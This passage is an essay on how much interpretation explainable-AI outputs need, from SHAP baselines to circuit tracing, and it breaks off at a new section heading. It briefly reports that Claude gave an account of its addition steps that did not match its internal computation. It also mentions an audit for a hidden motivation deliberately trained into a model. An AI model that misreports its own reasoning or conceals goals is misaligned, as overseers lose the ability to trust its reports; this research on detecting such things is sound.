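# How much interpretation explainable AI methods require, and whether their outputs are value-neutral

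## What explanation methods produce, and the claim that they let us observe a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops procedures for explaining why an AI system produced a particular output. The name generally goes back to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but the need is older. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component. An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one input to it, and returns something a person can read, such as a ranked list of inputs, a coloured image, a graph or a label for some part of the model's interior. The explanation output is what the method returns, before anyone has drawn a conclusion from it.

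Developers use these outputs to find faults in models, auditors use them to look for discrimination, and organisations use them to justify decisions about loans or treatment. All of them need to know how much interpretation an output requires. It might be like a thermometer reading, which anyone who knows the scale can read. Or it might mean something only after a person has chosen a question, labelled the result and drawn an inference. A related dispute is whether the outputs are value-neutral, meaning that people can produce and accept them without taking a moral or practical stand.

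A trained model is a mathematical function whose details no person wrote. Developers choose its general form but leave some of its numbers, called parameters, unset. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, such as records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. If a model has only four parameters, people can understand its rule by reading the formula. But a neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, passes its input through many layers of simple units called neurons and can have billions of parameters. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the strategies such models learn as inscrutable to their developers.

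A researcher who has a network can look up every parameter, compute the output for any input and alter any step to arbitrary precision, but this access does not guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a paradox. Part of the reason is that a single neuron often represents several different things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the link between them is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

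An explanation method does not make the model any less complex. It is a separate system with its own algorithm, and its account of the model can be wrong without affecting how the model works.

### Five kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to score loan applicants from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to repay. It lends to those who score 0.50 or higher. One applicant has an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and nine years in her job. She scores 0.42, so the bank turns her down.

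**Feature attribution** gives each input feature (each variable the model receives) a number for its contribution to this one prediction. SHAP, among the most widely used methods, does so by comparing the applicant with a reference distribution, a collection of other cases such as the bank's past applicants. It keeps some of her values, fills in the rest from the reference cases, records the model's average output, and does this for different combinations of features. The Shapley formula, a rule from game theory, then divides the gap between her score and the reference average among her features. If the reference average is 0.60, the output could look like this:

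| Input feature | Her value | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 30,000 | −0.10 |
| Debts | 12,000 | −0.12 |
| Years in job | 9 | +0.04 |

The contributions add up to −0.18, the change from 0.60 to 0.42. LIME, the other standard method, makes many altered copies of her application and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original, and returns the formula's coefficients. Both methods return one signed number per feature, but a SHAP value is the feature's share of that change, while a LIME coefficient is a slope near her case. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a common vocabulary for the field, adds that LIME's numbers hold only near the case and that neither method supports a causal reading.

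**Heatmaps** lay numbers of this sort over an image as colours. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for "chicken" would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. Other versions build on this calculation. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) compare four heatmap methods. Plain gradients measure sensitivity. Grad-CAM weights the gradients by how important different internal maps of the image are. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces values whose sum approximates the model's output, and Integrated Gradients explains an image only relative to a reference image. All four yield a coloured picture, but a red patch on the chicken's beak stands for a different quantity in each.

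**Counterfactual explanations** are altered inputs that would have led to a different decision. The method searches for an input x′ close to the applicant's x for which the model's score f(x′) reaches 0.50. For her, it might find that debts of 8,000 instead of 12,000 give a score of 0.51. Anyone with access to the model can check that by submitting the altered application. But an income of 36,000 with her debts unchanged would also reach 0.50, as would many combinations of the two changes. Mattioli and colleagues point to counterfactuals as the most obvious sign that explanations are almost never unique.

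**Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves** show how a person's score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For income, the method plots f(t, 12,000, 9) for every income t between, say, 10,000 and 80,000. The applicant's curve passes through 0.42 at her actual income, reaches 0.50 at 36,000 and might go flat above 50,000. Each computed point is an output of the model, with no averaging and no fitted surrogate model, so an ICE curve is about as close to a plain record of the model's behaviour as XAI gets. Some of those outputs may be for people who do not exist, since few applicants earning 80,000 may have her debts and job history.

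**Labelled internal features** are patterns of activity inside a network that researchers treat as single units and label. Producing them takes several steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million rarely active features replace the original neurons. To label a feature, they read passages of text on which it was active. For a given prompt, they computed a graph of which features drive which, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features driving "Texas" features, which together with features for "capital" led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group in the original model and activated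 a "California" group, the answer changed to Sacramento.

### The observational claim

The case for treating such outputs as observations starts from the fact that a trained model already exists in full. Every number in it has a definite value, and those values determine everything it does, so whatever explains its behaviour must already be inside it. On this view, a good method reveals that explanation much as a microscope reveals a cell that existed before anyone looked, and the reader contributes little beyond knowing how to read the display. This is the strongest form of the observational claim, and although parts of it have serious defenders, most of them don't defend all of it.

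The part about facts is hard to fault. Palacio and colleagues count a network's parameters, the equations connecting them and its gradients as "concrete, undisputed facts", provided the code has no bugs. Two laboratories that compute the same gradient on the same input should get the same number. Mattioli and colleagues accordingly classify the plain gradient heatmap under logical positivism, meaning it assumes that explanations exist and that people can attain them completely through observation. The method's inventors did not choose this label. Mattioli and colleagues classify the three other heatmap methods differently, so on their analysis even technically similar methods do not share the assumption.

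Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to close the gap between a number and an explanation. They argue that a network which performs well on new cases has absorbed regularities from its training data, and that the internal computations embodying those regularities are an implicit explanation of the output. They call the idealised version of this the ur-explanation and argue that there is only one. If they are right, interpretability research can succeed or fail at finding it. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs. If it only produces the same outputs, it has only "behavioural" faithfulness.

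In Anthropic's study of addition, Claude gave an explanation that matched its answer but not the steps it used to reach it. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers instead found two parallel paths inside the model, one that approximates the sum and one that determines the last digit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that observations in this field are "exactly precise". This is narrower than the full observational claim, because the precision applies only to weights and activations. They compare the features that are supposed to explain behaviour to subatomic particles, which are unseen and which researchers must posit and then discover.

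Olah and colleagues compare the study of neural networks to early microscopy, suggesting that the field may be where biology was when Robert Hooke published the first drawing of a cell. Their boldest claim is that "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." They support it with several tests on a family of neurons they call curve detectors. They generated images that excite these neurons most and got curves, and they found curves in the photographs that excite them. They also drew artificial curves and rotated real ones, and saw the response pass from one neuron to the next. They traced how earlier neurons feed the curve detectors and how later ones use them. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own understanding of the algorithm, and the copy behaved much like the original. If the researchers had merely projected their expectations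 onto the network, the copy would probably not have behaved this way.

But Olah and colleagues attach a condition to reading algorithms from the weights. They write that the weights become meaningful once you understand what features they connect. Someone has to decide that a neuron detects curves before the weight leading out of it can be read as part of an algorithm. Olah and colleagues also call their claims about features and circuits "deliberately speculative" and intend them partly as normative claims about how it is useful to understand networks. They report that researchers are divided over whether meaningful features exist and that the field has no agreement on what its objects of study are.

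Anthropic took up the comparison in 2025 and wrote of building "a kind of AI microscope". Its best argument that the instrument shows something real, rather than only what researchers expect to see, is a result that contradicted their hypothesis. They had set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes, but found features for "rabbit" active before Claude began the line ending in that word. When they suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit", and when they added a "green" feature, it ended the line with "green".

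The same laboratory gives extensive caveats about how much the reader does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for planned words in about half of the poems. They study the model through a replacement that captures it imperfectly, and they call their published diagrams "subjectively determined" simplifications and the short feature labels very rough interpretations. They fixed the labels and groupings before measuring the effects of their interventions, which guards against fitting the interpretation to the result. Even so, Anthropic warns that some of what appears may be an artefact of the tools, and estimates that a prompt of some tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, which does not fit the idea that the reader adds little.

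Anthropic's more recent *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contains the company's boldest wording. It concedes that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves" and need trained researchers to interpret them, but says that the outputs of its new method do, "literally". One copy of the model turns an internal activation into a passage of English. Another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original. In a test in which an auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model, the method raised the success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, without access to the training data responsible. The passages therefore carry information, but they also contain false statements. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the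 text. Such errors can persist because training rewards rebuilding the activation, which is possible even when some sentences in the passage are false. Anthropic's own researchers read the passages for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation, so the outputs still take considerable work to interpret.

### Faithfulness, interpretation and value-neutrality

The reader supplies the interpretation. Palacio and colleagues define explanation as a process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand them, and interpretation as "the assignment of meaning" to what that process returns. Suppose a heatmap has high values on the pixels of a chicken's beak. The output consists of numbers at positions, so concluding that the model detected the beak and connected it with the class "chicken" is an interpretation. Even reading the colours requires an agreement about whether red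 means high or low. Palacio and colleagues also count it as interpretation to say that the largest number in a classifier's final layer "is" the predicted class, though this reading is so widely accepted that it usually goes unnoticed. Every output therefore needs interpretation, though the amount varies.

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a conceptual framework for describing how explanations come about, defines interpretation differently. It separates interpreting, or "sense-reading", which is making sense of information one receives, from explaining, or "sense-giving", which is conveying an account to somebody else. Interpretation then happens at least twice. The bank's analyst reads the table of contributions, settles on the debts as the reason, and writes to the applicant that her debts were too high. The applicant then reads the letter using what she knows, and may take it as advice to pay something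 off before applying again, although the table did not establish that this would help. On this account, running SHAP is not interpretation, because it only produces candidate evidence.

The two works agree that a person assigns the meaning, but they disagree about how much the person matters. Palacio and colleagues hold that fitting an explanation to a reader's mental model should speed up understanding without changing the essence of the interpretation. Zhong holds that interpretation is inherently subjective and that two people may take different meanings from the same display.

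Philosophers of science call an observation *theory-laden* when what someone observes, or how she describes it, depends on concepts or assumptions she already holds. Olah and colleagues mention that researchers lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a detector of some texture that usually accompanies the object. Whether a researcher records a neuron as one or the other will depend partly on the concepts she already has. Her record can still be true, just as a radiologist can correctly identify a fracture where a layperson sees grey streaks.

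*Epistemic values* are qualities that count towards knowledge, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency. An analyst acts on an epistemic value when choosing a linear formula with three terms over one with thirty that fits equally well, because the shorter one is simpler. *Contextual values* are moral, social or practical, such as fairness, privacy or profit. An analyst who drops a feature from the display because it would provoke complaints acts on a contextual value. An output is *value-neutral* if people can obtain and accept it without a judgement that rests on contextual values. Theory-laden results can be value-neutral. For example, reading a voltmeter requires some electrical theory but no moral judgement.

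The microscope comparison makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether an output is faithful (matches what the model actually computes), how much interpretation it needs, and whether it is value-neutral. The answer to one does not settle the others. The sentence about a white jacket was in plain English, but it was false. Zhong describes the reverse, where an attribution is mathematically sound but its user can't understand it because the features are engineered or latent. If the bank's software had first compressed forty columns of transactions into a variable named "component 7", a contribution of −0.15 from component 7 could be exactly right about the model but mean nothing to the applicant until someone worked out what the component stands for.

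The counterfactual about her debts is faithful to the model's behaviour, since the altered application does score 0.51. It needs very little interpretation because it is a short statement about a sum of money. But the bank could have sent her the counterfactual about income instead, or both, and the model's scores do not determine which. Someone at the bank had to judge what is realistic and fair to ask of a person who earns 30,000, and that judgement rests on contextual values.

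## Choosing what an attribution measures

In the invented example, the software found two counterfactuals and somebody at the bank then picked one. A feature attribution requires choices before the software can return any number. Measuring how much her income counted against her means comparing her score with the score she would have had without her income. But the model needs a value in every field, so whoever runs the method has to decide what value to use in place of her income.

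A method's target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the precisely defined quantity it should compute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines the estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if someone could compute it exactly. The estimator is the procedure that approximates it. When two analysts report different numbers for the same applicant, one may have a poor estimate, or both may have correctly computed different estimands. More computing power helps only with poor estimates.

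### What the Shapley formula leaves open

The formula behind SHAP comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Suppose n players cooperate, and let v(S) be the amount that a group S could earn without the others. Player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of players in S and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The right-hand bracket is what i adds by joining S. The fraction is a weight: if the players arrive one at a time in random order, it equals the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/3 for arriving last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of arriving in the middle. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average amount that the player adds, over all orders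 of arrival.

When analysts apply this to a model, the players are the input features, the payoff is the model's output, and v(S) is the output "when only the features in S are present".

The formula's main attraction is a uniqueness theorem. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the whole payoff. *Anonymity*, which other authors replace with a similar axiom called symmetry, means that shares do not depend on the players' names, so two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share. *Dummy* gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group. *Linearity* requires a player's share of the combined payoff of two games to equal the sum of her shares in each.

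All four axioms concern how v is divided, and none mentions the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that an attribution involves two functions, the model f and the set function v, and that earlier axiomatic justifications did not cover how v is derived from f. They list published methods that all use Shapley's formula but derive v differently and get very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little harsh, since the theorem still holds for any given v. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states this condition explicitly. Its proof starts from a model, an input and a "simplification function", which turns a list of present and absent features into a complete input for the model, and shows that there is exactly one attribution once that function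 is given.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

A small model shows how much attributions depend on v. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs x₁ without using x₂. In the data, each input is 0 half the time, and the two inputs agree 80% of the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the attributions must divide the difference of 0.5 between x₁ and x₂.

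An analyst can treat x₁ as absent by drawing its value from the whole data set, regardless of the value of x₂. This breaks the link between the features and gives what *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls an interventional Shapley value. She can instead draw x₁ only from the cases in which x₂ has the known value, which keeps the link and gives an observational Shapley value.

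| Features present | v, link broken | v, link kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The tables differ in one cell. Keeping the link means that x₁ is 1 in 80% of cases where x₂ = 1, so the average output in those cases is 0.8. With two features, each order of arrival has weight ½. Breaking the link gives x₁ a value of ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and x₂ ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. Keeping the link gives x₁ a value of ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.35 and x₂ ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15.

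Both pairs of numbers are calculated correctly and satisfy all four axioms. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to v. In the right-hand column, x₂ raises v from 0.5 to 0.8, so it can receive 0.15 even though the model doesn't use it.

The interventional values measure how the output depends on the inputs the model receives. The value for x₂ is zero because changing x₂ while leaving x₁ alone would not change the output. The observational values measure how much learning a feature's value helps someone predict the output. Someone who could see x₂ but not x₁ should raise her guess from 0.5 to 0.8.

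An auditor who confuses the two questions can understate a model's use of a forbidden feature or see use where there is none. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) imagines a removals firm whose model recommends every male applicant and no women, without using lifting ability. In the invented data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined, which keeps the link between sex and lifting ability, gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, so a rule based only on sex appears to be based half on lifting ability. Breaking the link gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, in which a forbidden feature receives credit although the model doesn't use it.

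Chen and colleagues see a use for giving credit to features a model leaves out. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four health and income measures, without body mass index. Observational values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the other measures. If the omitted feature were race, such credit would suggest that the model might be relying on stand-ins for it, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find them.

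They argue that neither version is right for every purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In the loan experiment, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their means one by one, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. The test nearly guarantees this result, because for a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is also how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its mean.

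The other experiment is more informative because it has an independent right answer. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because observational values spread credit to correlated genes that the model dropped. But a model that spreads weight across correlated genes did about as well with interventional values. That model took seconds to tune, whereas the preparatory calculation for the observational values took six hours.

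Each version also has a technical problem. Breaking the link means running the model on combinations that may never occur. Keeping it requires cases that match the applicant, and for continuous measurements there may be none. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of a person's values occurs elsewhere in the data, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. They had a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten received identical attributions. One remedy is to count patients with similar values as matches, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to set that threshold.

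Specialists still disagree about the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), v is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley methods. The paper reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the link for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer to keep it in risk management. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) agrees with Chen and colleagues that the choice should depend on the question, and adds an option for people who want to know about causes in the world. That option needs assumptions about which features influence which others. Neither column of the table includes such assumptions, so the 0.15 for x₂ is not evidence that x₂ causes anything.

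### Compared with whom?

Suppose the analyst settles on breaking the link. She still has to say which cases will supply the missing values, and this can reverse the sign of an attribution. Take a simpler bank model that adds up points for each feature, with 0.01 for every thousand of income, and an applicant who earns 40,000. Chen and colleagues give the interventional value for a linear model as

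φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the mean in the reference distribution. If the reference distribution is all applicants and their mean income is 30,000, her income contributes 0.01 × (40 − 30) = +0.10. If it is approved applicants and their mean is 50,000, her income contributes 0.01 × (40 − 50) = −0.10.

Both calculations use the same model, applicant and formula. Her income is higher than the average applicant's but lower than the average successful applicant's. If the bank's letter lists only "income: +0.10", she may reasonably conclude that income was not her problem.

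Merrick and Taly found a milder version of this in real data. Their model, also trained on LendingClub loans, gave a high-income borrower a 0.28 probability of default, and they treated the application as rejected. Compared with all applications, the borrower's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00 to the risk. Compared with accepted applications only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts remained the largest factor, rising from 0.10 to 0.11. Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should consciously choose the reference cases, since people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. For example, a student with a B+ wants to know how her essay differed from those that got an A−, which a comparison with all the essays wouldn't show. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*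 (2021) gives the same advice.

Some changes of reference data matter much less. *RelShap* (2026) claims that choosing between the training data and the full data set has negligible impact as long as their distributions are similar. This is true for that comparison because two samples of the same population have nearly the same mean, so βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) barely changes. But approved applicants are a different population from all applicants because the bank selected them.

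Sampling also adds ordinary error. When Merrick and Taly explained a bicycle-rental forecast using 100 reference cases, the hour of the day got an attribution of −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. Using more reference cases brings the estimate closer to its target. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) contrasts sampling with another common shortcut, replacing the reference cases with a few cluster averages. That changes the reference distribution, so the calculation converges on a different target.

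Even a precise average can mislead. In the bicycle model, the hour's mean attribution was only 3 rentals because positive and negative values cancelled out, yet the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of comparisons with a single reference case.

The analyst also chooses which output to explain. A lender's model may produce a probability, the same prediction expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and a yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between these outputs can change the signs of attributions and even which feature ranks first.

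### LIME, heatmaps and counterfactuals

LIME has no v, but its linear formula depends on which altered copies of the application count as near. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 per thousand of income up to 50,000 and is flat above that, and an applicant earns 45,000. A line fitted to the scores for incomes between 40,000 and 50,000 has a slope of 0.01, but one fitted between 20,000 and 70,000, with equal weight throughout, has a slope of about 0.0065. The wider neighbourhood makes income look about a third less influential, although the model is the same.

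LIME can also fit its formula to a simplified version of the inputs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that the standard software sorts every continuous feature into four bands by default, so a coefficient refers to being in a certain income band rather than to income itself. In a model of census incomes, this default raised the median fit of LIME's formulas (R², where 1 is perfect) from 0.545 to 0.620 because the formulas were describing something simpler.

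For heatmaps, the corresponding choice is the baseline, which a plain gradient doesn't use. With the score that levels off at 50,000, an applicant who earns 60,000 has a gradient of zero for income, as if income played no part. Integrated Gradients multiplies the input's distance from a baseline by the average gradient along the straight line between them. With a baseline of 30,000, it attributes +0.20 to the same applicant's income.

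In image work, the baseline is often an all-black image. A pixel that is black in the photograph does not differ from this baseline, so its attribution is exactly zero, however much the classifier depends on it. For example, a heatmap can highlight the black pixels in a chicken's eye if the baseline is white, but not if it is black.

Counterfactuals need a definition of "close". Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg add up the absolute changes in all features and choose the counterfactual with the smallest total (*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, 2024). The applicant who scored 0.42 could get the loan by cutting her debts by 4,000 or by earning 6,000 more. Measured in money, the change in debts is smaller. But analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation to make features in different units comparable. If the standard deviation is 8,000 for debts and 20,000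 for income, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, and the software returns the change in income.

Someone also decides which features may change. Without a restriction, the nearest successful applicant might be ten years younger. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a similar choice for attributions. If the baseline shares the applicant's age and other unchangeable features, only features she can change receive credit. They see this flexibility as useful but acknowledge that it makes the result harder to interpret, because a reader has to know the baseline.

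### How the data records a feature

Some of these choices are made before anyone thinks about explanations, such as whether a database stores age in years or in bands. Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that sorting age into bands could change its SHAP importance considerably, and that merging two racial categories could reduce the reported importance of race to nearly zero. They warn that a vendor could use such changes to hide a model's dependence on a protected feature.

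Patel tested whether LIME reacts in the same way. He trained a model to predict whether people in a US census extract earned over $50,000, then kept it fixed while he replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band. He used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. He explained the same 120 predictions each time, with three repeats for SHAP and five for LIME. Both methods rely on random sampling, so their results vary slightly even when nothing has changed. To measure this noise, he also reran each method on the unaltered ages with new random draws, a control that such studies often lack.

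| Age bands | SHAP: median change in age's attribution | SHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal headcount | 0.0062 | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal headcount | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal headcount | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's attribution for age moved by more than its noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the control, the other four LIME results would have looked like findings. In those four conditions, a person who compared two single runs could not tell the effect of banding from chance. The results don't rule out an effect, because Patel used the same random draws for the original and banded ages, whereas the noise figure compares different draws.

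The large ratios for SHAP also need some caution because its noise was tiny. SHAP values here are in units of probability, so the change that was 59 times the noise is about two percentage points, and the change with ten bands is about a tenth of a point. Depending on the bands used, only 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people moved to the other side of the decision. But for 45% to 94% of the 120, the decision stayed the same while age's SHAP value changed by more than nearly all of the noise. Checking only whether the model still made the same decisions would have missed these changes.

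The rankings barely changed. In every condition, the median correlation between the original and new rankings was at least 0.979 (1 means an identical order), and the top three features were the same in the median case. Patel reports this as a null result. Rerunning LIME on unchanged data disturbed its rankings more (0.944) than banding the ages did, though here too the shared random draws make the effect of banding look smaller. How the data records age therefore matters less to an analyst who wants a shortlist of important features than to one who quotes the size of age's contribution in a letter. The study covers one feature, one model and one data set, so this may not hold elsewhere.

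Patel also works out why the SHAP values changed. When the standard SHAP software fills in values from the reference cases, rounding ages before or after that step gives the same result. Explaining the model with banded ages is therefore equivalent to explaining the original model after rounding the ages of both the person and the reference cases. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29.2 years old. SHAP correctly computed a different quantity, which nobody had deliberately chosen.

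LIME's smaller response doesn't make it the safer method. SHAP values have to add up, so any change in the prediction must appear in the features' values, whereas LIME's formula can put it in the constant term. LIME may also smooth over the steps that banding creates. Patel's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Once the target is stated, is the rest calculation?

Defenders of explanation methods can accept all of this and still deny that attributions are a matter of opinion. Once an analyst has specified the model, the input, the output to explain, the reference distribution and the rule for absent features, the Shapley values are fixed. Anyone who doubts the 0.35 can recalculate it. An economist who reports median income instead of mean income has also made a choice, but people don't call the median subjective for that reason.

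*Statistics and explainability* (Ghidini, 2024) builds a research programme on this idea. It proposes defining explanations as statistical estimators, with error bars and guarantees, which would avoid the subjective human assessment that currently prevails in the field. Bordt and colleagues offer a general form in which an explanation is a statistic of a function. It takes a model, a probability distribution and a data point, and returns a few numbers. This makes the reference distribution an explicit input instead of a software setting.

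The reply is correct as far as it goes. The disagreement between +0.10 and −0.10 disappears once each number is reported with its reference group. But this means that "the contribution of income" does not name a quantity until somebody completes the description, and examining the model more closely will not complete it. Ghidini herself lists defining a purpose for explanations among the open problems that statistics does not solve.

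Bordt and colleagues recommend the statistical view but go further, saying that a statistic "has an interpretation" only if it captures an everyday question and the connection between the two is clear. Counterfactuals meet this standard because they answer the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Feature attributions generally don't. They are supposed to show which features were important, but different methods give such different results that they can't all be capturing the same idea. Because the everyday idea of importance is informal, no strict proof can show that a formula captures it. The best substitute is to list the properties that any acceptable formula must have and show that only one formula has them all.

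Shapley's axioms look like an argument of this kind, and Sundararajan and Najmi tried to repair it by stating axioms about the model itself rather than about v. They did prove a uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley, which replaces absent features with the values of a single baseline case, but they also proved one for Integrated Gradients from a list that differs in one axiom. Baseline Shapley's list requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its attribution. The other list instead requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.

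Both requirements sound reasonable, but they lead to different attributions. For a model that outputs (x₁ + x₂)³, with the input (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions must sum to 216. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. An analyst who wants axioms to determine the attribution must first choose between the axioms, and under either theorem she must still choose a baseline. The bank could compare the applicant who earns 40,000 with everyone who applied or with those who got a loan. The choice depends on what the applicant wants to know, and perhaps also on what the bank owes her, rather than on anything in the model.

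## Testing explanation methods as instruments

An analyst who has fixed the target quantity can still be wrong about what the result shows. People consult an attribution to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, or a heatmap to find out whether a network has learned to recognise beaks, but the software computes neither directly. Biologists once had similar doubts about what microscopes showed. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of histology (the study of living tissue), would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, calls such a ban "perfectly sensible", because the microscopes of the time mainly revealed their own distortions. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether certain globules produced by the instruments themselves were part of living material.

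### What earns an instrument trust

Hacking asked in 1981 whether we see through a microscope, and theory plays only a small part in his answer. Before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how a microscope forms an image, biologists already rightly believed much of what they saw through one. Users of the field emission microscope first thought its pictures of molecules were shadows. They later decided that diffraction produced the pictures instead, but kept trusting them.

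Hacking thinks trust in an instrument comes from what people do with it. A biologist pushes a tiny glass needle into a cell, watches it go through the wall, and sees fluid leave the tip when she turns a screw. She also checks one instrument against another. An electron microscope had shown small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope was creating them. The test was to place slices on a metal grid with lettered squares, photograph them with both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, and match the pictures. The dots were in the same places. The two instruments rely on unrelated physical processes, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. Biologists could therefore conclude that the dense bodies were real without knowing what they were.

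The grid provides a separate test. Its makers draw it large in ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result, so everyone knows what it should look like. Any kind of microscope shows the same letters.

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguish data from phenomena. To find the melting point of lead, scientists take repeated thermometer readings. The readings scatter, because each also depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and the attention of the observer. The readings are data, and the melting point, about 327°C, is the phenomenon. Scientists estimate it from the average of the readings, which need not equal any one of them. Data are peculiar to one experimental set-up, but a real phenomenon should be detectable by several procedures. If only one very specialised procedure detects an effect, scientists suspect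 an artefact.

In XAI, the explanation output is data, while a claim such as "this model penalises debt" is about a phenomenon. A single output, such as a contribution of −0.12 from debts, is not the whole truth about how the model treats debts, just as one thermometer reading does not establish the melting point of lead. Two outputs that differ do not refute the claim either, because data about the same phenomenon can vary, as thermometer readings do.

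These cases suggest four tests. Researchers can try the method on a question whose answer they already know, as with the grid. They can run it where there is nothing to find and check whether it still shows something, as early microscopes showed the globules. They can compare it with methods that work differently. And they can act on the explanation, as the biologist does with her needle, and check whether the model responds as predicted.

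### Known answers

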